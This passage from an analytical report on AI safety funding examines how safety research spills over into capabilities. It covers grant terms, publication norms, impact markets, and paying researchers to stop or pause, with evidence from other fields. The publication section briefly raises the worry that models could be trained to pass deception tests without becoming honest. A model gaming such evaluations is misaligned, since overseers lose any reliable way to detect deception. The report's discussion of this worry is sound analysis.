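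A funder that requires reports can learn about changes it would otherwise miss. DSIT requires them monthly, while Foresight asked for two a year. DSIT's recipients must also disclose any outside contribution to the project, which the department can refuse, and any expected change of ownership. DSIT would therefore hear if an AI company were about to buy a grantee, and could stop paying if the sale would fundamentally change the work. But the ownership rule wouldn't apply if the company hired the lead researchers instead. A funder could therefore ask in each report who has left, where they went, and which companies have requested the code or data.

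The right to stop funding is the strongest of these tools. DSIT can suspend, reduce or end a grant, or demand repayment, if the recipient changes the project, makes too little progress or gave misleading information in its application. The rule on misleading information could be useful against relabelled capabilities projects, although it would be hard to prove that an applicant had misled anyone about something on which experts disagree. DSIT can't use these powers just because a project produces a result that helps capabilities. It could still end the grant, because either side can do so for any reason with 30 working days' notice, but it would get back only unspent money.

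A funder cannot take back an idea once a project has produced it. Under DSIT's template, the recipient owns what it creates, and both sides may go on using "techniques, ideas or know-how" from the project in their normal business. If the Stanford optimiser team that UK AISI supports found a faster way to train models, a funder with DSIT's powers could cancel the rest of the project, but the team could keep using the method and tell others about it. The department can audit recipients for up to seven years after a grant ends, but the audits cover spending and compliance with the agreement. These terms protect a funder well against misspent money but do little about the rare breakthrough that does most of the harm.

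### Publication

Capabilities researchers can't use a result until they hear of it, so limiting publication is a more direct way to reduce the danger that safety research will advance capabilities. For this reason, Guest and colleagues propose sharing some dual-use findings only with people working on safeguards. They name the UK institute and the Frontier Model Forum as organisations that had shown interest in arranging such exchanges. But they think restricting findings in this way will often be the wrong strategy, because it goes against scientific openness and makes a finding harder to check or build on.

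The loss of checking is especially serious in interpretability, where a method can produce a convincing explanation of a pattern that arose by chance. If only ten trusted people see a new way to detect deception, perhaps none of them will try to reproduce the results, and a developer may rely on a detector that doesn't work.

Researchers debated this publicly in 2023, partly because the H3 architecture had drawn on interpretability research. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the answer depends on the project. They recommended showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They expected fundamental insights into how models work to be riskier than methods for detecting a particular behaviour. They also warned that a researcher who has published five minor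 results without harm has learned little about the danger of publishing a major one. They gave another reason for secrecy, unrelated to spillover, which is that developers who know every test for deception may train their models to pass those tests without making them honest.

One commenter thought researchers should obviously publish, since so few people worked on interpretability compared with capabilities. Another replied that it is "all one tech tree", meaning that aligning a network and improving it require largely the same knowledge. On this view, interpretability tools were safe to publish in 2023 only because they were too weak to help much with either capabilities or alignment. A third participant guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%. That is about ten times the speed-up implied by Habryka's estimate for RLHF, so it is hard to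 believe for interpretability alone.

Universities would find secrecy particularly difficult. A researcher at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish something either way, and that it would be better for them to publish alignment research than capabilities research. A funder that restricted publication would probably lose many academics, because their careers depend on papers.

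Secrets are also hard to keep. Nobody had a tested answer when someone asked how a trusted group could work outside a single organisation. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a result within a year, by accident or on purpose. If members act independently, the chance of a leak is 18% with ten members and 64% with fifty. A group large enough to check a result properly may be too large to keep it private for long, though even a year's delay could be useful.

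Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, who contributed opinions to the post, argued that if research would be too harmful to publish, it is usually better to work on something else. A funder should therefore ask whether the results would be too harmful to publish before approving a grant, while the team can still choose a different method. It is much harder to ask researchers to hide a result after two years of work.

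Most interpretability researchers still publish openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's unsolved problems in a public journal. Its authors include Nanda, Casper, and researchers from Anthropic and Apollo Research. Some people now see improving capabilities as a reason to do interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, and encourages researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement.

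Funders' rules on publishing and sharing results vary widely. AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that it would decide on any publication limits case by case, and DSIT's template lists publishing results among the costs a research grant can cover. Foresight Institute's 2025 programme offered to respect confidentiality, but its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed in October 2026, required grantees to release their code, data and outputs as open source. Foresight worries that a few organisations will control AI, and openness helps to prevent that. But its *Secure AI Grant* supports open-source research assistants, many of which a capabilities team could use as easily as a safety team.

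For most grants, open publication is the better default, because ordinary spillover is small and checking the results is valuable. A funder could add a narrow exception that requires 30 days' notice before a team releases anything likely to make general-purpose models much cheaper to train. The funder and the team could then agree on a delay, a partial release or a private warning to developers' safety teams.

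### Prizes and payment after the fact

A funder that pays only for finished work can examine the result and look for spillover into capabilities before spending anything. A capabilities project relabelled as safety research would have to produce a real safety result to get paid. But paying this way also changes which projects researchers want to attempt.

Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 20 units of harm. On average it does 5 units of harm, so nobody should attempt it. Now suppose a funder pays the researcher the full value of any good the project does and nothing otherwise. The researcher has a 50% chance of receiving 10 and loses nothing if the project goes wrong, so the expected payment is 5. Anyone who could do the work for less than that could expect to profit from trying. An ordinary grant doesn't create this incentive, because the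 researcher gets the same salary whatever happens.

Some people have proposed turning such payments into a market. *Impact Markets*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of someone who needs $1 million to end malaria in Senegal. That person sells shares in the project to investors, who hope to make a profit. If the project succeeds, foundations buy its impact from the investors.

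Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that impact markets would reward gambling with other people's safety. Shares in a disastrous project are worth nothing, the same as shares in a project that had no effect, so investors may pay a high price for a project they all expect to do more harm than good. The problem is worst in fields where projects can accidentally do great harm, and one of their examples is research that brings powerful AI closer.

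One proposed remedy is for the final buyers to pay for the lower of the project's actual value and its expected value when it began. In the example, the expected value was −5, so they would pay nothing even after a success. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that buyers would stick to this. People who know that a project succeeded tend to think it was always likely to. If buyers put the original chance of success at 80%, they will calculate an expected value of +4 and pay. A single careless buyer can also keep the price up, no matter how many careful buyers refuse to pay.

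Readers suggested making researchers pay for harm. In the simplest version, a researcher deposits money before starting, and the funder destroys it if the project turns out to be harmful. The table shows how this would change the example.

| Arrangement | Researcher's result after success | Researcher's result after harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for success only | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| With a deposit of 10 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
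| With a deposit of 20 | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| With a deposit of 20, if the funder notices a quarter of all harm | +10 | −5 on average | +2.5 |

To make the researcher's average match society's, the deposit must be at least as large as the possible harm, and that amount is enough only if the funder always notices the harm. The funder usually wouldn't notice harm from spillover. If it noticed a quarter of all harm, the deposit would have to be four times as large, or 80. Few researchers could afford that, and a large deposit would also deter people with good but risky projects.

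Insurance would spread the cost. An insurer that expected a 50% chance of 20 units of harm would charge a premium of at least 10, enough to make the project unattractive. The researcher wouldn't need to own 20 units, but would have to buy the policy before starting, when few people are thinking about selling their results. Someone would also have to decide afterwards how much harm the project had done. One reader proposed a trusted board of evaluators for this, but its job would be hard, since well-informed people still disagree about whether RLHF, for example, did more good than harm.

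Betting against bad projects wouldn't solve the problem either. If shares have a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and are otherwise worthless, their fair price is $100,000, even if the other 90% of outcomes are disasters. Anyone who bet on a lower price would lose money on average.

The team building an impact market replied that it had spent most of the nine months to March 2022 thinking about these dangers. It argued that prize contests already carry similar risks, and that nobody can stop rich people from rewarding whatever they like. It also expected large savings, because a funder who hopes that one grantee in ten will succeed would have to examine only the successes, while investors with local knowledge did the rest of the vetting. This would appeal to foundations short of grantmakers, but it leaves investors to look for dangerous projects, and they gain by overlooking the danger.

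Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought in 2022 that launching such markets would probably do more harm than good, though they weren't confident. They also wanted funders to pay for work on the markets only in advance, because people paid afterward for building them could profit from the same one-sided bet. For AI safety, payment after the fact makes most sense when failure is harmless. A funder could safely offer prizes for reproducing published interpretability results or finding errors in a safety benchmark, but shouldn't offer a large prize for a new training method.

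### Reviewing a grant afterwards

Evidence of spillover mostly appears after a grant has ended. A useful review would start with what the funder expected, including a written estimate of the chance of serious spillover. If a foundation made 200 grants and gave each a 2% chance of serious spillover, it should find about four cases. If it finds twelve, its grantmakers have probably been too optimistic and should screen more strictly.

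The reviewer should then find out where people used the result, starting by asking the grantees, who often know who has asked for help with their code. For each use, the reviewer should record whether it made a system safer, more capable or both, and whether the developer already had a similar method. Finding no uses would be weak evidence that a training method went unused, since companies could have adopted it secretly, but stronger evidence for a public test, since companies would have had reason to mention using it.

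Funders need to read citations as well as count them, because a capabilities paper may cite a safety project as a courtesy, to compare results, or because it borrows the project's central idea. A citation count would treat H3 and Hyena, the two papers in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, as equal, although H3 made more specific use of the research on induction heads.

Reviewers should also track the careers of everyone who worked on the project. They could record each person's employer and role one and three years later. The role matters because "works at an AI company" covers both safety and capabilities jobs. As with fellowship alumni, reviewers should consider what each person would probably have done without the grant. The funder should get everyone's agreement to this tracking at the start.

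A single review usually comes too early to catch later uses of the research. A review at the end of 2022 could have connected the research on induction heads to H3, but not to Mamba and the commercial models that came later. A short questionnaire after one, three and five years would burden recipients much less than DSIT's requirement that they keep their financial records for seven years, and a funder could investigate only its largest grants and a random sample of the rest.

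Existing reports mostly serve other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute checks each final report to see whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes, so a project could pass despite a large spillover. EA Funds published its reasons for many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants when it made them. Some applicants disliked the publicity, and EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) explains that the managers showed grantees the text before publishing it. These reports record what the managers expected, which a later reviewer would need, but they were published too early to show what happened. Founders Pledge came closer with its account of FAR.AI's manipulation tests, but that account covers only one success.

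No large AI safety funder appears to publish regular reviews that cover harm as well as benefits. Grantees who report bad news could lose their next grant, and grantmakers have little reason to publicise their own mistakes. A funder could promise not to penalise honest reports of spillover and pay an outsider to write the review. It could also publish totals without naming projects, which would show other funders how often spillover happens without revealing which ideas to copy.

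## Paying researchers to stop or pause

A donor who thinks safety and capabilities research are too hard to separate might prefer to pay capabilities researchers to stop. No donor appears to have tried this in AI. Most of the proposals are forum posts, and they range from buying three months of someone's attention to buying a whole company.

### The proposals

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, suggests giving the world's thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months. Anyone who found a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute would get another $100 million. It predicts that nearly everyone would accept and hardly anyone would make progress, and that those who failed would then be more likely to tell colleagues that alignment was a real, unsolved problem.

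The scheme would cost $1 billion and take at most 250 researcher-years out of capabilities research, which is at least $4 million per researcher-year. It would be much better value if it led some participants to change careers. If a tenth of them stayed out of capabilities research for the next ten years, the same money would take out another 1,000 researcher-years.

Readers worried that participants would come back with a thousand supposed solutions and no agreed way to judge them. One suggested appointing judges whose majority decision would be final, and starting with the 50 most influential researchers. Another thought that a committed sceptic would go home believing that alignment researchers worry about cases that will never happen. The same reader thought ten hours of conversation might be enough to persuade someone without a settled opinion.

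Employers were another obstacle, since ordinary contracts don't let staff take three months off and managers might dismiss anyone who accepted. Some readers welcomed this conflict because it would start an argument inside the companies. Others preferred to negotiate with the companies, perhaps for an eighth of the researchers to take part at a time over two years.

*Recruit the world's best for AGI alignment* proposes paying exceptional people much more to do safety research, such as $5 million for a year. Its examples are the mathematician Terence Tao, the competitive programmer Gennady Korotkevich and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Contracts could be as short as three months, and fees could reach $1 billion. Most of these people weren't building AI, so hiring them would add to safety research without taking much away from capabilities research.

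A larger idea is to buy the leading Western AI projects and close them. One person who raised it wondered whether $1 trillion would be enough, and whether researchers would sign binding contracts not to do similar work for a fixed period. $1 trillion is no longer enough to buy even Anthropic. Former shareholders could also invest the proceeds in a competitor, and every competitor would want to hire the staff, so the buyer would need the contracts as much as the company.

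*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, relies on collective action and offers no payment. Researchers would sign a pledge to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory signed. They could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research. A survey would first look for values of N and K that researchers could accept. A website would then check where signatories worked and publish a running total for each laboratory, with the laboratories' names hidden. It would reveal signatories' names only once every laboratory had reached N.

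The author's list of laboratories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each of these seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, there would be a 21% chance that all of them would reach it. But leaving some laboratories out would weaken the pause. One commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join.

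Many researchers are willing to express concern in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not promise to stop working, which would be a much greater sacrifice than signing.

### The cost of removing one researcher

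A donor who pays 100 researchers to leave will not end up with 100 fewer people in capabilities research. The cost of each researcher-year actually removed is

P / [(1 − a)(1 − q) − e]

P is the amount paid to one person to stay out of capabilities research for a year, and a is the share of recipients who would have left anyway. Companies replace a share q of those who leave because of the payments with people who would otherwise not have done capabilities research. The payments also attract e newcomers to the field for each person paid.

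Suppose a donor pays 100 people $1 million each. If a = 0.3, the payments cause 70 departures. If q = 0.8, companies replace 56 of those people, so the field loses 14 researchers, at about $7 million each. If the payments also attract 10 newcomers (e = 0.1), the field loses only 4, at $25 million each. With 14 newcomers (e = 0.14), the field stays the same size, and with more than 14 it grows.

| Case, with P = $1 million | a | q | e | Net change per 100 people paid | Cost per researcher-year removed |
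|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | −14 | $7.1M |
| Some newcomers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −4 | $25M |
| More newcomers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +6 | none removed |
| Most would have left anyway | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | −6 | $16.7M |
| Companies replace nearly everyone | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 | −3.5 | $28.6M |
| Companies replace only half | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −35 | $2.9M |

These shares are guesses. The closest evidence comes from programmes that paid weapons scientists, forest owners, fishing crews and farmers to stop or change what they did.

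Paying a capabilities researcher to stop is a poor use of money even at the $7.1 million in the starting example. The same money would increase this year's safety funding of about $1.8 billion by 0.4%. If 10,000 people do capabilities research, removing one of them shrinks the field by 0.01%. A donor who values a 1% increase in safety funding as much as a 1% reduction in capabilities researchers would therefore do about 40 times as much good by funding safety research.

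Paying researchers to stop compares better when they matter far more than average, but they also cost far more. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Matching that would cost $62.5 million a year, or about $446 million per researcher-year removed at the same values of a and q. That is a quarter of all safety funding, so the researcher's absence would have to slow capabilities research by about 25% to be worth the money. If nobody could replace this researcher, the cost would fall to $89 million and the necessary slowdown to 5%, which still seems too much to expect from one departure.

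### How the payments change behaviour

The researchers most willing to accept a payment are those who were already closest to leaving. Suppose 50 researchers at a large company will leave the field this year whatever happens. If a donor offers $1 million each, these 50 accept and so do 100 others, so *a* = 1/3. If the donor offers $500,000, the same 50 accept but only 25 others do, so *a* = 2/3. With *q* = 0.8 and no newcomers, halving the payment leaves the cost per researcher-year unchanged at $7.5 million.

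A donor could try to exclude people who have already resigned or are close to retirement, but many others who are likely to leave anyway are impossible to identify. Some will be researchers who worry about what they are building, and losing them could make a company more reckless. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a similar objection by the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that criticism of AI developers mostly discourages the careful ones. Payments would also mostly attract worried researchers, unless they were large enough to attract people with no worries about AI.

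Whether a company replaces a researcher depends on how long they are away and how many others leave at the same time. A company is unlikely to hire someone to cover a three-month absence, but it may postpone the researcher's project until they return. If the researcher leaves for good, the company can spend their salary on a successor. If hundreds of people leave every major laboratory at once, the companies have to compete for the same few replacements. This is the best argument for a conditional pledge, which could lower q in a way that separate payments can't.

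An unexpected, one-time offer is less likely to attract newcomers to the field. A donor can limit it to people who already worked in the field on a date before the announcement, so nobody gains by joining afterwards. If the donor repeats the offer, people will come to expect it. A 5% yearly chance of receiving $1 million adds $50,000 to a researcher's expected annual pay. Researchers could also show the offer to their employers and ask for a raise. If ten of them stayed for higher salaries, the donor would have spent nothing and removed nobody, but would have made capabilities research a better-paid career. Another danger, raised in the 2022 proposal, is that approaching top researchers with huge sums might convince more of them to try to build AGI first.

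Payments for not doing something also reward people who threaten to do it. An engineer might spend $50,000 preparing a believable plan for a cheaper way to train large models, then offer to drop it for $1 million. The engineer would profit on average if the donor were more than 5% likely to pay. The donor would struggle to tell a bluff from a sincere plan, and every payment would encourage more threats. A company could do the same on a larger scale by announcing a project it never meant to finish. The best defence is to choose recipients before announcing the scheme, based on their past work, and to refuse all unsolicited offers, even sincere ones.

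Recipients could also take the money and carry on in secret. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, published in August 2026, reports an informal conversation with a critic of pauses known as antra. Antra argued that the reward for breaking a pause would be enormous, and that capabilities research needs less computing power than people think. A country gains little from a secret weapon until others know about it, whereas AI is useful even when it is kept secret. Antra doubted that governments could restrict the training of new systems for more than three or four years without someone defecting.

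Antra was discussing pauses imposed by governments, but individuals would be even harder to monitor. A donor can find out whether a researcher has a new employer, but not whether they privately advise former colleagues. Withholding the payment until the end of the year helps only partly. If a researcher could earn $300,000 from secret consulting and would lose a $1 million payment if caught, the donor would have to catch at least 30% of cheaters to make cheating unprofitable.

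Paying people to move into safety research avoids some of these problems. The donor gets a year of safety work from each recipient even if companies replace everyone who leaves, and colleagues would notice if a recipient did little of it. But the recruits would be skilled at making models more capable, so their safety projects would probably have more spillover into capabilities than most.

### What garden leave shows

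The closest existing practice is garden leave, in which an employer keeps paying someone who has resigned but doesn't let them work for a competitor. Google DeepMind uses it for some of its staff in the UK. According to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, former employees said that six months was common, including for people who worked on the Gemini models, and that senior researchers had to wait a year.

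Google pays little for these absences because employees agree to them before they have another offer. A donor who approaches a researcher later has to compete with that offer. If a researcher earns $500,000 a year and a competitor offers $2 million, six months of garden leave costs Google $250,000, while a donor might need $1 million to buy the same six months. Even on full pay, some researchers resent the wait. One former employee described a year as "forever in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said that staff wrote to him every week asking how to get out of their contracts.

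The law is a bigger difficulty for a donor. California doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and in 2023 it extended this rule to agreements signed elsewhere. British courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable, and German law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. TechRepublic quotes Google defending its contracts as protecting its "legitimate interests" in sensitive work. A donor has no trade secrets to protect, so a court would probably be less willing to enforce a contract whose only purpose is to keep someone out of a whole field. In practice, the donor couldn't prevent a researcher from going back to capabilities work, but could stop paying them.

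Google's motive also differs from a donor's. Google wants to keep what its staff know about Gemini away from competitors for a few months. It can do that even if it hires a replacement the day someone leaves, but for a donor the replacement would cancel most of the benefit. Garden leave does keep skilled people out of the field for a while, but Google would have reason to pay for it even if this didn't slow AI progress.

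A donor could build on this arrangement by offering people on garden leave another six months' pay to delay their return to work. They are easy to identify, and their former employer has little reason to object. But most already have another job waiting, so the donor would have to outbid a company that clearly wants them.

### Employees who own shares

A company can pause its own capabilities research without outside money, but its staff may resist if much of their wealth is in its shares. If a long pause cut the share price by 20%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million. If as many as 2,800 Anthropic employees each hold $10 million in shares, they would lose a total of $5.6 billion, about three times what the main private funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

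Staff can also make a pause fail by leaving. If a company pauses and its best capabilities researchers join competitors, it loses them permanently and the competitors speed up. Managers who expect this may never pause. An unpopular pause could provoke a staff revolt like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

An AI company could pay staff mainly in cash, which keeps its value during a pause. A company that has already given out shares could buy some back, although buying $10 million of shares from each of 2,800 people would cost $28 billion. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its employees will be able to sell them and buy other investments, but those who expect the company to keep growing may not want to.

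A company or donor could instead insure employees against the fall in price. If a long pause had a 5% chance of happening and would cost employees $5.6 billion, the insurance would cost $280 million on average. The largest funders could afford that, but they would need the full $5.6 billion available when the pause began. It would also be strange for a charity to compensate people already worth millions.

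Planning what staff would do during a pause is cheaper. Each capabilities researcher could have a second role to take up if the company paused, perhaps on a safety project. Engineers who maintain servers or clean data could mostly carry on as before. The company could warn staff early and offer long paid leave to anyone it had no other work for. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training.

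Small delays may not hurt shareholders. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced that it had postponed its next training run. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement, such as the proposal for laws that would slow competitors too. But the rise suggests that fear of the stock market is a weak excuse for refusing a delay of a few weeks.

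### What a pause buys now

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

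The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate the effect of Anthropic delaying its big training run by six weeks. The median result in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Staff and AI agents can look for better methods, and the training run will benefit from whatever they find.

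Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others thought faking a pause would be too risky because an employee would expose it. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the date of one training run.

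Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. He proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that these waits would achieve more than the postponed training run, because they apply to every new model.

| Measure | Until AI fully automates AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
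|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that a company would continue its research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland welcomes the wait as a first step but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

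A donor can roughly estimate the value of these delays from what the safety field spends, which is about $1.8 billion a year, or $4.9 million a day. At that rate, two or three extra days before dangerous systems arrive allow about $12 million of safety work, and the two to four weeks gained from a 14-day wait allow roughly $70–140 million. Anthropic's six-week delay could still be worth much more than $12 million if it produces a better-aligned model that nobody can steal, but that benefit would come from the security and alignment work rather than the later date.

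The value of extra time depends heavily on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats that productivity as unknown. The companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a year of safety research at a laboratory's usual rate reduces the danger of every later model by 64%. Under the same assumption, a month reduces it by 8% and two and a half days by 0.7%. The 64% figure comes from fitting the paper's model to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it is an informed guess.

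Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In the main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common limit on capabilities research would lengthen this to 69 months. If only one laboratory accepts the limit, its competitors slow down, but less than they would under a common limit. This is another reason for a pledge to cover every laboratory, and a reason to doubt any scheme that pays people at only one or two.

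Amodei opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports slowing down enough for safety work to keep up.

Automation also makes paying researchers to stop less effective. Without AI help, a team that loses half of its researchers works half as fast. If AI agents do 80% of the team's work five times as fast as people would, losing half of the researchers slows the team by 36%. If agents do 95% of the work at that speed, it slows the team by 17%. To halve the team's speed, a donor would also have to persuade the company to switch off some of its agents, which no employee can promise.

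These figures allow a rough estimate of what a paid version of the conditional pledge would achieve. Suppose a donor promises six months' pay, at $1 million a year each, to 100 signatories at each of the seven laboratories. The donor owes $350 million if every laboratory reaches 100 signatories, and nothing otherwise. If 10,000 people do capabilities research, agents do 80% of the work and nobody replaces the 700 who leave, research slows by about 4% for six months. That is a delay of about a week, in which the safety field would do about $36 million worth of work.

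Counting only the delay, the donor would therefore pay about ten times what the walkout was worth. The money also couldn't solve every problem that might stop people from signing. Foreign researchers on some American visas have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs, and the pledge's author knew of no sure way to verify a work email address without the employer finding out. To justify the payment, a donor would have to believe, as the author does, that hundreds of researchers walking out together would push governments to act, and that this would slow AI far more than the researchers' absence.

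## Evidence from paying people to stop in other fields

A donor who pays capabilities researchers to stop has to guess how many would have stopped anyway, how many their employers will replace, and how many newcomers the money will attract. Governments and charities have paid people to stop working on weapons, felling trees, fishing and ploughing, and researchers have studied what those people did next. These activities aren't much like AI research, but the studies give some idea of how large such effects can be.

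### Weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists were working on its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. Many lost much of their income, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, for example on cancer drugs and nuclear reactor safety. By the end of 2017, according to ISTC, over 76,000 scientists had received a total of $569.4 million in research grants, or about $7,500 each.

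This was a lot of money in Russia at the time. Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) found that more than 62% of the employees it surveyed in Russia's nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. ISTC and a sister centre in Ukraine paid senior weapons scientists $20–22 a day, tax free, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors. At that rate, 100 days of project work could pay someone on $50 a month more than three years' salary.

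The best evidence on whether the money worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in the winter of 2002–03. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, gives the figure as 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest. If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the minds of 13 in every 100 recipients. At $7,500 per recipient, that would be about $58,000 for every scientist who lost interest in leaving, which is very cheap if it kept even one of them out of a hostile weapons programme.

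But the grants weren't awarded at random. Scientists with friends and colleagues in the West may have been more likely to win a Western grant and less likely to want to live in North Korea. Scientists who had won only Russian grants were more willing to leave than those with Western ones, so skill at winning grants probably doesn't explain the difference, but sympathy for the West still might. ISTC's own programme also paid for the survey, and anyone hoping for another grant had a reason to say they wouldn't leave. Russia's nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people governments worried about most.

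Critics also argued that the grants kept weapons institutes running. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) describes visits to six institutes that had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. One institute's yearly budget had fallen from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Institute directors told the auditors that ISTC grants were crucial to their budgets and helped them keep their core scientists. The programme's former deputy chief believed that its old leaders tolerated foreign money because it kept the institutes intact when Russia couldn't pay for them. The grants could also free Russian money for military institutes that American inspectors had never been allowed to enter.

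American officials accepted that these risks were real but thought it would be more dangerous to leave the scientists without support. The grants had also given the American officials some access to more than 30 institutes. Officials at three institutes said they had turned down questionable research proposals from countries of concern because they had promised the United States not to work with those countries.

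A similar programme run by the US Department of Energy drifted further from its purpose of redirecting former weapons scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that 54% of the 6,453 people paid on the 97 projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have done much weapons work for the Soviet Union. At 10 of the 22 institutes that the auditors contacted, officials said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

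The comparison with AI fails mainly because capabilities researchers earn so much. Offering the same proportional increase to a researcher on $500,000 a year would cost a donor about $1.75 million for 100 days' work. Scientists also became less tempted to leave Russia as its economy recovered. *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (Schweitzer, 2012) reports that Russian officials began to say in 2006 that the centre had finished its main job. Russia gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw. Capabilities researchers are not in a temporary economic crisis, and the offers they would have to refuse have been getting larger.

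### Forests in Uganda

Ball and Gerber could only compare scientists who had grants with scientists who didn't. A trial in western Uganda gives much stronger evidence because it randomized who was offered payment. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial, which covered 121 villages and offered payments to forest owners in 60 of them for two years. Owners who enrolled received 70,000 Ugandan shillings a year for each hectare if they conserved their trees. According to *Cash for Carbon*, a report on the trial by the broadcaster WTTW, the typical owner had two hectares and received about $56 a year, while the average Ugandan household earned roughly $1,000.

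The team measured tree cover on high-resolution satellite images. It fell by 4.2% in the villages with payments and by 9.1% in the others, so the programme prevented slightly more than half of the expected loss.

But most of the forest would have survived without payment. In the villages that received no offer, about 91% of the tree cover was still standing at the end. Owners who had no plans to cut down trees could enrol and collect the same amount per hectare as owners who were about to clear their land. The programme was still good value because it paid so little per hectare. WTTW reports that the benefit of the delayed carbon emissions was about twice the cost. If a donor paid capabilities researchers $1 million each to leave, and 90% would have left anyway, the donor would spend $10 million per extra departure, not counting the effect of companies hiring replacements.

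Owners could also have protected the forest they were paid for and cut trees somewhere else. Jayachandran and colleagues looked for this and found no evidence that enrolled owners had moved their clearing to nearby land. But a trial in 121 villages can't rule out every kind of displacement. If timber became slightly scarcer, traders might buy more from another district, where the extra felling would be too far away or too thinly spread to notice. A national programme would be more likely to displace felling in this way.

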